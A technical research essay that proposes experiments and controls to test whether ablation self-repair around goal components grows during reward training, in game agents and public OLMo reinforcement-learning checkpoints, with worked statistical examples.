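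The same problem can create a trend across checkpoints. Researchers often look for goal components by ablating parts of the network and seeing which ablations spoil the behaviour. This favours components with little measured repair at that checkpoint. Suppose the average repair fraction is 0.4, the selected components measure 0.2, and again half of the variation is real. Their expected repair fraction on new levels is 0.3, so repair will seem to rise at the next checkpoint although nothing has changed. Selecting components this way at the last checkpoint would produce an apparent fall instead.

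### Units that do nothing

Some units in reward-trained networks are almost never active, and removing them doesn't reduce performance. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer. They call a unit dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of zero, only units that never activate are dormant.

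"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" found that the share of dormant units rose steadily in agents learning Atari games with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action. Removing the dormant units during training did not reduce the agents' performance.

A rise in the share of dormant units over training can mislead anyone who measures robustness by performance after random damage. As an invented example, suppose an experimenter removes 100 units at random from a layer of 1,000, and the share of dormant units rises from 5 to 40 per cent over training. The expected number of working units removed falls from 95 to 60. The agent will probably cope better with the damage at the later checkpoint, even if no part of the network compensates for any other.

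A measure based on direct effect avoids this error. A unit whose output is always zero has no direct effect, so removing it leaves nothing to repair, and its repair fraction is undefined rather than high. Researchers should still set a minimum direct effect to exclude units with only slight activity.

Dormant units could also bias the comparison with the imitation arm. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier, the share of dormant units fell if the labels stayed fixed but rose sharply each time the labels were reshuffled. They conclude that changing targets are a main cause of dormancy in DQN, whose targets depend on its own changing estimates. A copy trained on fixed recordings would probably have fewer dormant units than the agent and so look more fragile under random damage. Sokar and colleagues studied agents for video games and simulated robots, so it is unclear how far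 this applies to language models.

An early ablation study shows how an agent can withstand damage without any self-repair. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) took networks that had learned to control a robot guiding a metal loop along a curved wire, divided the units of the second-to-last layer into ten groups, and removed one group at a time. Removing most groups changed the robot's action little, and no removal destroyed an ability completely. Lillian and colleagues compare this to the brain's resistance to damage. But only the output units come after this layer, so no later component could have compensated for the loss. The remaining groups must already have been contributing enough to preserve some of each ability.

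Researchers should exclude dormant units from the components they ablate but keep them among the components that might compensate, because a backup that switches on only after damage looks just like a useless unit in the intact network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a constructed example in which a perfect backup and a useless unit have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units from otherwise undamaged agents, so their result does not rule out such backups. Researchers can find them by ablating the goal components and checking which dormant units become active.

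Activity is also a poor criterion for matching in some architectures. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined an agent whose network has residual connections and normalisation, as transformers do, in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*. A test based on activations missed many units that could no longer learn and flagged others that still could. Liu and colleagues therefore score units by the size of the loss gradient they receive.

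That score measures whether a unit can still learn, not what it contributes now. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a unit can have a large activation while its loss gradient is zero. Under the paper's own test, a unit is silent only if its activation and a gradient based on the network's outputs both vanish. Matching should use direct effect first, with activity as a further check.

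### Relevance as a matter of degree

One can object that a capable agent has no components unrelated to its goal. If reward was the coin-collecting agent's only training signal, training was unlikely to build components that did not help it earn reward. Avoiding hazards, for example, keeps the agent alive long enough to reach the coin, so a goal realist might expect the network to compensate for the loss of a hazard-avoiding component. On this view, a robust goal would produce an equal rise in compensation for both sets of components.

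The objection is right that a strict division into relevant and irrelevant components is artificial. But if we treat every useful component as part of the goal, no result of the comparison could count against goal robustness. The realist therefore needs to predict some difference between components that depend on this particular goal and components that would be useful for almost any goal.

Researchers could look for this difference by giving each component a relevance score. The maze experiment suggests a simple one:

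relevance = (D − N) / D

D is the change in behaviour from replacing a component's activations with those from a level where the coin is elsewhere, and N is the change when the replacements come from another level with the coin in the same place. A component that affects behaviour only through the coin's position scores 1. A component that controls jumping should score close to 0, even if the agent relies on it heavily.

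The formula gives 0.30 for the cheese-tracking channels and −0.11 for the random ones when applied to Mini and colleagues' average changes in action probability. A negative value is best read as no relevance. The formula gives 0.73 for the same cheese-tracking channels when applied to the preferred moves at the squares where the two routes split. The score depends heavily on where researchers measure it, so they should use the same situations at every checkpoint.

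They could then fit

rise in repair fraction = constant + b × relevance + terms for direct effect, depth and activity + error

If b is close to zero and the estimate is precise, redundancy has grown about equally throughout the network. If b is 0.3, a component with a relevance of 0.8 gains 0.21 more compensation than an otherwise similar one with a relevance of 0.1. Components in one network may share the same backups, so they are not independent data points, and the result should be checked across several training runs.

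A graded score also suits components that serve several goals, because a two-way split would have to assign shared weights to one goal or the other. In the Craftax agent, for example, the weights that changed most when it learned to hunt zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, presumably because both tasks require exploration and combat.

The regression needs components of both low and high relevance to the goal, and a pretrained language model may be a better source of low-relevance components than an agent trained from scratch. If developers train the model by reward on maths problems, the heads that match pronouns to names should matter little to the reward. Since confidence tends to rise most on the training task, comparing a component that solves equations with one that chooses pronouns is fair only if the analysis also accounts for growth in the logits each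 one affects.

Low relevance scores across all components would also be informative. If the agent has learned to go right, moving the coin will hardly change its behaviour, and no component will have a stable, high relevance to the coin. Rising repair in that agent could still protect a goal, but the researchers would have misidentified it.

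## One experiment with all the controls, and which confounds defeat it

Comparing components within one agent completes the four checks. Researchers have tried something like each of them, but on different networks and with different measures, so one can't simply add up the results. These are the closest cases:

| Study | What it compared or held constant | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Compensation in a model trained without reward or dropout | One finished model, whole layers only |
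| Rushing and Nanda | Single heads in several model families, with an estimate of the normalisation effect | Finished models, no measure of behaviour |
| Rohweder and colleagues | Training data with and without hidden topics, over ten seeds | Raw repair only, no reward |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Pushes towards the true answer and in random directions, at several checkpoints | No ablation, one training run per model |
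| Ahmad and colleagues | The same statements and doses before and after tuning | Two points in training, no alternative form of tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems that both models solved with answers of similar length | No ablation, no model with equal extra supervised training |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agents and copies with the same architecture and starting weights | Networks that do not allow a measure of self-repair |
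| Mao and colleagues | Two checkpoints trained on the same answers and random rewards, 16 runs each | Accuracy only |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Removed sets of heads with equal damage, output change and depth | No measurements during training |
| Mini and colleagues | Cheese-tracking channels and random channels in one agent | No measure of repair, channels of unequal influence |

None of these studies measured self-repair at several checkpoints of a reward-trained agent, and no other published study seems to have done so with all four checks.

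### Five arms from one starting network

This experiment is a proposal with invented settings. It uses small transformers that play a game with a coin and a gem in every level.

All arms start from the same network, which has learned to predict the moves of recorded players. Some players went after coins, some after gems and some after neither, so the network should begin with rough versions of the components for both objects. Without them, the repair fraction would be undefined at the start, and there would be nothing to measure in the arms that never learn to collect anything.

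| Arm | Training after the split | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | Reward for touching the coin | Nothing, as this is the agent under study |
| Imitation | Learns the coin agent's action probabilities, stage by stage | The behaviour itself, without reward |
| Fixed arbitrary reward | Reward for touching the gem | Learning any goal of this difficulty from reward |
| Random reward | Reward by chance, as often as the coin agent earned it at that stage | Updates that teach nothing |
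| Untouched copy | None | Drift in the measurement |

For each seed, researchers would train a new starting network and then all the arms that branch off from it. They would do this at three network sizes, say 1, 4 and 16 million parameters.

Researchers would compare the coin agent with its copy at checkpoints where both collect the same number of coins, and with the gem agent at a checkpoint where it collects as many gems as the coin agent collects coins. They should fix the target scores in advance, for example at 60, 75 and 90 per cent. If a checkpoint just reaches 90 per cent on a few test levels, luck has probably raised its score, so they should choose checkpoints on one set of levels and confirm their scores on another. The random-reward arm and the untouched copy may never reach the target scores, so researchers would match them on the number of updates instead and use them only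 to check the procedure and the measurement.

Two networks with equal scores can respond very differently to further training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems. After training with the same reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent. The shared starting network removes this kind of difference at the outset, but the arms may develop it later. Researchers should therefore also report scores on harder levels and each arm's entropy.

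The repair measure involves many choices, and someone who makes them after seeing the curves can find a rise in almost any data. Before measuring repair, researchers would commit to the following:

- At every checkpoint, goal components are those that pass the same test, in which only the coin (or the gem, for the gem agent) moves. Each has a control in the same layer with a similar direct effect and level of activity.
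- Ablation sets a component to the midpoint between its activations on two levels that differ only in the position of the object it responds to, which is a dose of 0.
- Researchers remove all goal components at once, and separately remove all the controls at once.
- The repair fraction is the total self-repair over all test levels divided by the total direct effect removed, with the normalisation scale frozen.
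- The share of coins that the agent still collects after the ablation is a separate outcome.

Dividing totals avoids the extreme fractions that arise at single levels where a component contributes little. Removing components together matters because any left in place can keep carrying the signal. In models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that disturbing both at a low dose moved later units by more than the sum of the two separate effects. They attribute the excess to the part of the signal that one neuron still carries when only the other is disturbed. Removing components one at a time could therefore give a different repair curve from removing them together.

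### Which reinforcement-learning checkpoints are public

Researchers could try out the measurement on published language models before training any agents. The most useful family is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and say the release includes every training stage and checkpoint. The model card for *Olmo 3 7B Think* explains how to load a reinforcement learning checkpoint by its step number, such as step 1,375.

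The RL-Zero branch of the family comes closest to the proposed design. Ai2 trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning in separate runs for maths, code, instruction following and general chat, plus one run that mixes them. Each run could be a different-objective control for the others. Maths and instruction following would make a better pair than maths and code, which probably share many components. The mixed run is less suitable because it improved less in each domain than the specialised runs did, according to Ettinger and colleagues. The coding checkpoints that Ravulapalli and Chadha probed came from RL-Zero, and the main version of Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code* is the checkpoint from step 3,000.

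Two older Ai2 models, *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct* and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, have a reinforcement-learning checkpoint for every 20 training steps. They would allow a comparison of two very different sizes, although both had gone through instruction tuning before reinforcement learning began. Other open projects, Marin and Apertus, also document intermediate stages of training, but the evidence for reinforcement-learning checkpoints is clearest for OLMo.

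These releases still lack several arms. The list of RL-Zero models in Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* includes no imitation arm, no repeated seeds and no random-reward model. Ettinger and colleagues did train the base model on random rewards, and its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell, which they take as evidence that the test problems had not leaked into the training data. This is encouraging for a control arm, but one flat run doesn't guarantee that the next will be flat. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, some random-reward runs improved greatly while others from the same checkpoint did not.

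OLMo includes training on reward but lacks repeated seeds, and Pythia has the opposite limitation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten Pythia seeds at each model size to date when individual capabilities appeared, but only during pretraining, without reward. Anyone who uses public checkpoints should also confirm that they differ. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded Pythia-2.8B because of duplicate weights, which would have looked like a plateau in a repair curve.

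Matching two reinforcement-learning runs on training steps has a precedent. *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, a version of Ai2's model with about 1,850 further steps on the original data, is a control for a model that had the same number of steps but also trained on logic problems.

Repeating such runs many times is expensive with larger models. Ai2 extended one reinforcement-learning run of its 32-billion-parameter model by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or 4,704 GPU-days. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their cost estimate, this comes to about $226,000, and 25 such runs for a single arm of the experiment would cost $5.6 million. Small game-playing networks are therefore the realistic choice for the full experiment.

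### What remains of a rise of 0.25

The estimate subtracts twice. Within each arm, researchers calculate how much more the goal components gained than the irrelevant ones:

growth = (goal − irrelevant repair fraction, late) − (goal − irrelevant repair fraction, early)

They then compare arms:

estimate = growth in the goal arm − growth in a control arm

The subtraction within an arm takes out redundancy that grows throughout the network. The subtraction between arms takes out whatever makes goal components gain more even in the control. The numbers in this table are invented:

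| Arm | Goal components | Irrelevant components | Gap between them | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.45 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Imitation | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.44 | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Fixed arbitrary reward | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0 |

In the coin agent, the repair fraction of the goal components rises by 0.25. The irrelevant components gain 0.17 in the same agent, so only 0.08 is specific to the goal components. The copy shows half of that 0.08 even though it received no reward. That leaves 0.04, or 16 per cent of the original rise.

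The estimate relative to the gem agent is 0.08, because the gem agent's goal components gained no more than its irrelevant ones. Researchers should report both estimates instead of averaging them or choosing the larger, because the comparison with the copy concerns learning from reward and the one with the gem agent concerns this particular goal.

Subtraction assumes that the influences add up, but they may not, because the repair fraction has less room to rise as it approaches 1. One can check whether this matters by comparing proportional changes in the unrepaired loss. In the coin agent, this loss falls from 0.70 to 0.45 for goal components and from 0.72 to 0.55 for irrelevant ones, or to 64 and 76 per cent of its starting value. In the copy, the figures are 71 and 78 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of component is still larger in the coin agent, so the conclusion holds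 on both scales. A result that changed direction between scales would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Training runs are the replicates

Growth will vary between training runs even within one arm. For two arms of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of growth between runs, and d is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With an invented σ of 0.05 and the difference of 0.04 from the example:

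n = 2 × 0.05² × 2.80² / 0.04² ≈ 24.5

The experiment therefore needs about 25 seeds per arm. Detecting the difference of 0.08 from the gem agent would take only seven or eight, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

It is tempting to save money by training one agent and one copy and testing both on thousands of levels. But levels, like prompts for a language model, are not independent replicates of training. If one agent happened to develop strong backups because of its initial weights, they would affect its results on every level. The variance of growth has two parts:

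σ² = (variation between runs)² + (variation between levels)² / m

where m is the number of test levels for each run. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.04 between runs and 0.6 between levels. With 400 levels, σ = √(0.0016 + 0.0009) = 0.05, as in the example. With 40,000 levels, σ falls only to 0.0401, and the experiment still needs 16 runs per arm.

Treating levels as replicates would hide this. With one run per arm and 40,000 levels, the standard error would appear to be 0.004, and a difference of 0.04 would look like overwhelming evidence. Yet two runs of the same arm would differ by about 0.045 on average from the seed alone. Ravulapalli and Chadha compute confidence intervals for comparing two kinds of probe by resampling test episodes, and they state that these intervals do not cover training seeds or prompt templates.

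Using too few runs also inflates the effects that reach statistical significance. With five runs per arm, a measured difference would typically have to be about 0.07 to be significant. If the true difference were 0.04, a significant positive result would usually overstate it by 80 per cent or more.

If the coin agent and the copy from the same starting network tend to have high or low growth together, researchers could use fewer runs by analysing the difference within each pair. A correlation of 0.5 would roughly halve the number needed. Researchers can't count on this correlation in advance, and a small pilot study would give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With five pilot runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

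Without the savings from pairing, 25 seeds, four trained arms and three sizes require 300 training runs, plus 75 starting networks. Even that many runs are too few to tell whether the estimate grows with size. Detecting a change of 0.04 between two sizes takes about 50 seeds per arm at each size, because the comparison involves four noisy averages instead of two. With 25 seeds, it makes more sense to treat the three sizes as repetitions of the experiment than as a measurement of a trend.

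### Confounds that researchers can correct

Some confounds distort the repair fraction, but researchers can still correct it. If they saved the checkpoints, they can measure again without training anything.

Normalisation belongs here because researchers can freeze its scale during the forward pass.

Researchers can also correct for dose by recalculating the replacement value at each checkpoint from the pairs of levels. If a component no longer distinguishes the two levels of a pair, it has probably changed roles, and no choice of dose will help.

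Output scale is the hardest of the three to correct, because the repair fraction removes only uniform growth. To correct for uneven growth, researchers also have to compare arms with similar entropy, which is possible if the arms overlap in confidence. If the coin agent is always more confident than every copy, no such comparison is possible, and the problem becomes as serious as a lack of overlap in capability.

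### Confounds that defeat a positive result

Other confounds leave a rise without an interpretation, however precisely researchers measure it.

One confound is a lack of overlap in capability between the controls and the agent. The estimate depends on how much a control would compensate if it were as capable as the agent. If no control run becomes that capable, this number has to be extrapolated, and more seeds only make the extrapolation look more precise without making it more accurate. The remedy is to train controls that reach the agent's scores.

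Choosing goal components by the repair they show is just as damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 components of the coin agent all truly gain 0.17, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. If researchers call the eight components with the largest measured growth the goal components, those eight will show an average gain of about 0.31. This apparent excess of 0.14 is larger than the 0.08 in the worked example, although no component truly differs from the others. Making the same mistake in the control arm would cancel the bias only if both arms were equally noisy. Researchers have to choose the components again by function, on other levels.

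Without an imitation arm, the researchers in the worked example could report an excess of 0.08 for goal components, but they would not know how much of it also appears in a copy trained without reward. The copy's share is half in this example, but it could have been none or all. The other arms can't be used to measure that share, because the gem agent also learned from reward and the random-reward agent never learned the behaviour. The researchers could still make the narrower claim that compensation grew more around the coin than around the gem.

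If a component label does not refer to the same function at every checkpoint, the early and late values measure different things, and rescaling cannot fix that. Researchers can repeat the functional test at each saved checkpoint, but if no component passes it before step 2,000, for example, the curve has to start at that step.

A null result can still be valid despite some of these defects. If goal components gained no more than irrelevant ones in the coin agent, there is no excess for an imitation arm to explain, so omitting that arm matters much less. A lack of overlap in capability is more serious, because greater capability could have lowered the repair fraction and hidden a real difference.

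### How to read each pattern of results

The table assumes that the arms overlap in capability and that researchers selected and labelled the components properly.

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Repair rises in the untouched copy | The measurement drifts, and researchers have to fix it before reading the other arms |
| The random-reward arm shows as much growth as the coin agent | Updates alone may produce the growth, if this arm's behaviour stayed the same |
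| Goal and irrelevant components gain equally in the coin agent | Redundancy grew throughout the network |
| The coin agent and its copy show equal growth, above that of the gem agent | The growth goes with coin-seeking behaviour and does not require reward, though the copy may share the goal |
| The coin agent shows more growth than its copy but the same as the gem agent | Learning a goal from reward adds compensation, whatever the goal, and exploration could be the reason |
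| The coin agent shows more growth than both | Something about learning this goal from reward adds compensation, unless the coin is simply easier to see |
| Repair rises, but the damaged agent collects no more coins than before | Action scores recover without any gain in behaviour |
| The estimate is close to zero with a narrow interval | Any goal-specific rise is smaller than the interval allows |
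| The estimate is close to zero with a wide interval | The experiment had too few runs to support a conclusion |
| The estimate is clearly below zero | The control gained more goal-specific compensation than the agent, which counts against the inference |

A null result rules out only effects outside its confidence interval. With 25 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.05, an estimate of exactly zero has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.03 to 0.03, which rules out the 0.04 change in the worked example. With five runs per arm, the interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.07, so a rise or fall of 0.04 remains possible.

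Even a precise null result would not show that the goal is fragile, because an agent that spreads coin-seeking over many parallel components can withstand damage with a repair fraction of zero. The number of coins collected after the ablation would reveal this kind of robustness, so the experiment should include that number as a separate outcome.

### The same backup in unlike situations

An agent could pass every control without having anything like a single goal. The coin agent may have learned many separate habits, such as jumping when the coin is across a gap and climbing down when it is below. Suppose each habit has its own backup and reward training strengthens all the backups. The repair fraction of the goal components would then rise, possibly by more than in the copy, in the gem agent or around irrelevant components. The estimate averages over levels, so it would look the same as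 if one set of backups supported the goal everywhere.

The two cases differ in which components do the repairing. A backup for jumping is no use when the agent has to climb, but a backup for pursuing the coin should help whether the agent has to jump or climb. The following test of this difference is also a proposal, and nobody seems to have tried it on a reward-trained agent.

1. Choose two situations that require different actions and show the coin differently. In situation A, a large coin lies across a gap to the right. In situation B, a small coin lies down a ladder to the left.
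2. In each situation, remove the goal components and find the later components whose reaction restores the right action. These are the situation's backups.
3. On new levels of situation B, remove the goal components again while freezing A's backups at their intact outputs, so that they can't react.
4. Compare the repair lost in this way with the loss from freezing B's own backups, and with the loss from freezing matched components that are not backups.

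The search in step 2 has to come after the removal, because backups can look unimportant before it. In GPT-2 Small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The results could look like this, again with invented numbers:

| What researchers freeze in situation B | Repair fraction | Repair lost |
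|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| B's own backups | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Matched components that are not backups | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A's backups, if both situations share them | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A's backups, if each habit has its own | 0.43 | 0.07 |

A simple score compares A's backups with B's, after subtracting the loss from freezing unrelated components:

transfer = (loss from A's backups − unrelated loss) / (loss from B's backups − unrelated loss)

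With shared backups, transfer is 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.71. With separate habits, it is 0.02 / 0.35 ≈ 0.06.

High transfer could still come from a backup that responds to any damage. To check this, researchers would remove a matched set of hazard-avoiding components and freeze A's backups again. If freezing them reduces repair just as much, the backups are not specific to the coin. The backups might also restore only the agent's ability to see the coin. Researchers could test this with a level where the coin is behind glass, visible but out of reach. A backup for seeing the coin should respond there too, while one for pursuing it should respond less, provided the agent has learned that it can't get through glass.

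Evidence on whether the same units respond under different conditions is mixed. Ahmad and colleagues disturbed the true-or-false verdict in three ways: changing the core neurons' activations, applying a learned perturbation throughout the network, and doing both. Of the 31 units they tested with all three, 15 came to support the correct verdict every time, on both true and false statements. But the three conditions were different kinds of damage to the same task, rather than different situations. On ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons compensate for an ablated attention head on different prompts.

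Low transfer between single neurons may therefore be normal for any function. Researchers should also measure transfer between whole heads and layers, and run the same test on an irrelevant function, such as avoiding hazards in two different situations. If coin-seeking backups transfer no better than hazard-avoiding ones, the sharing is a general feature of the network and isn't evidence about the goal in particular.
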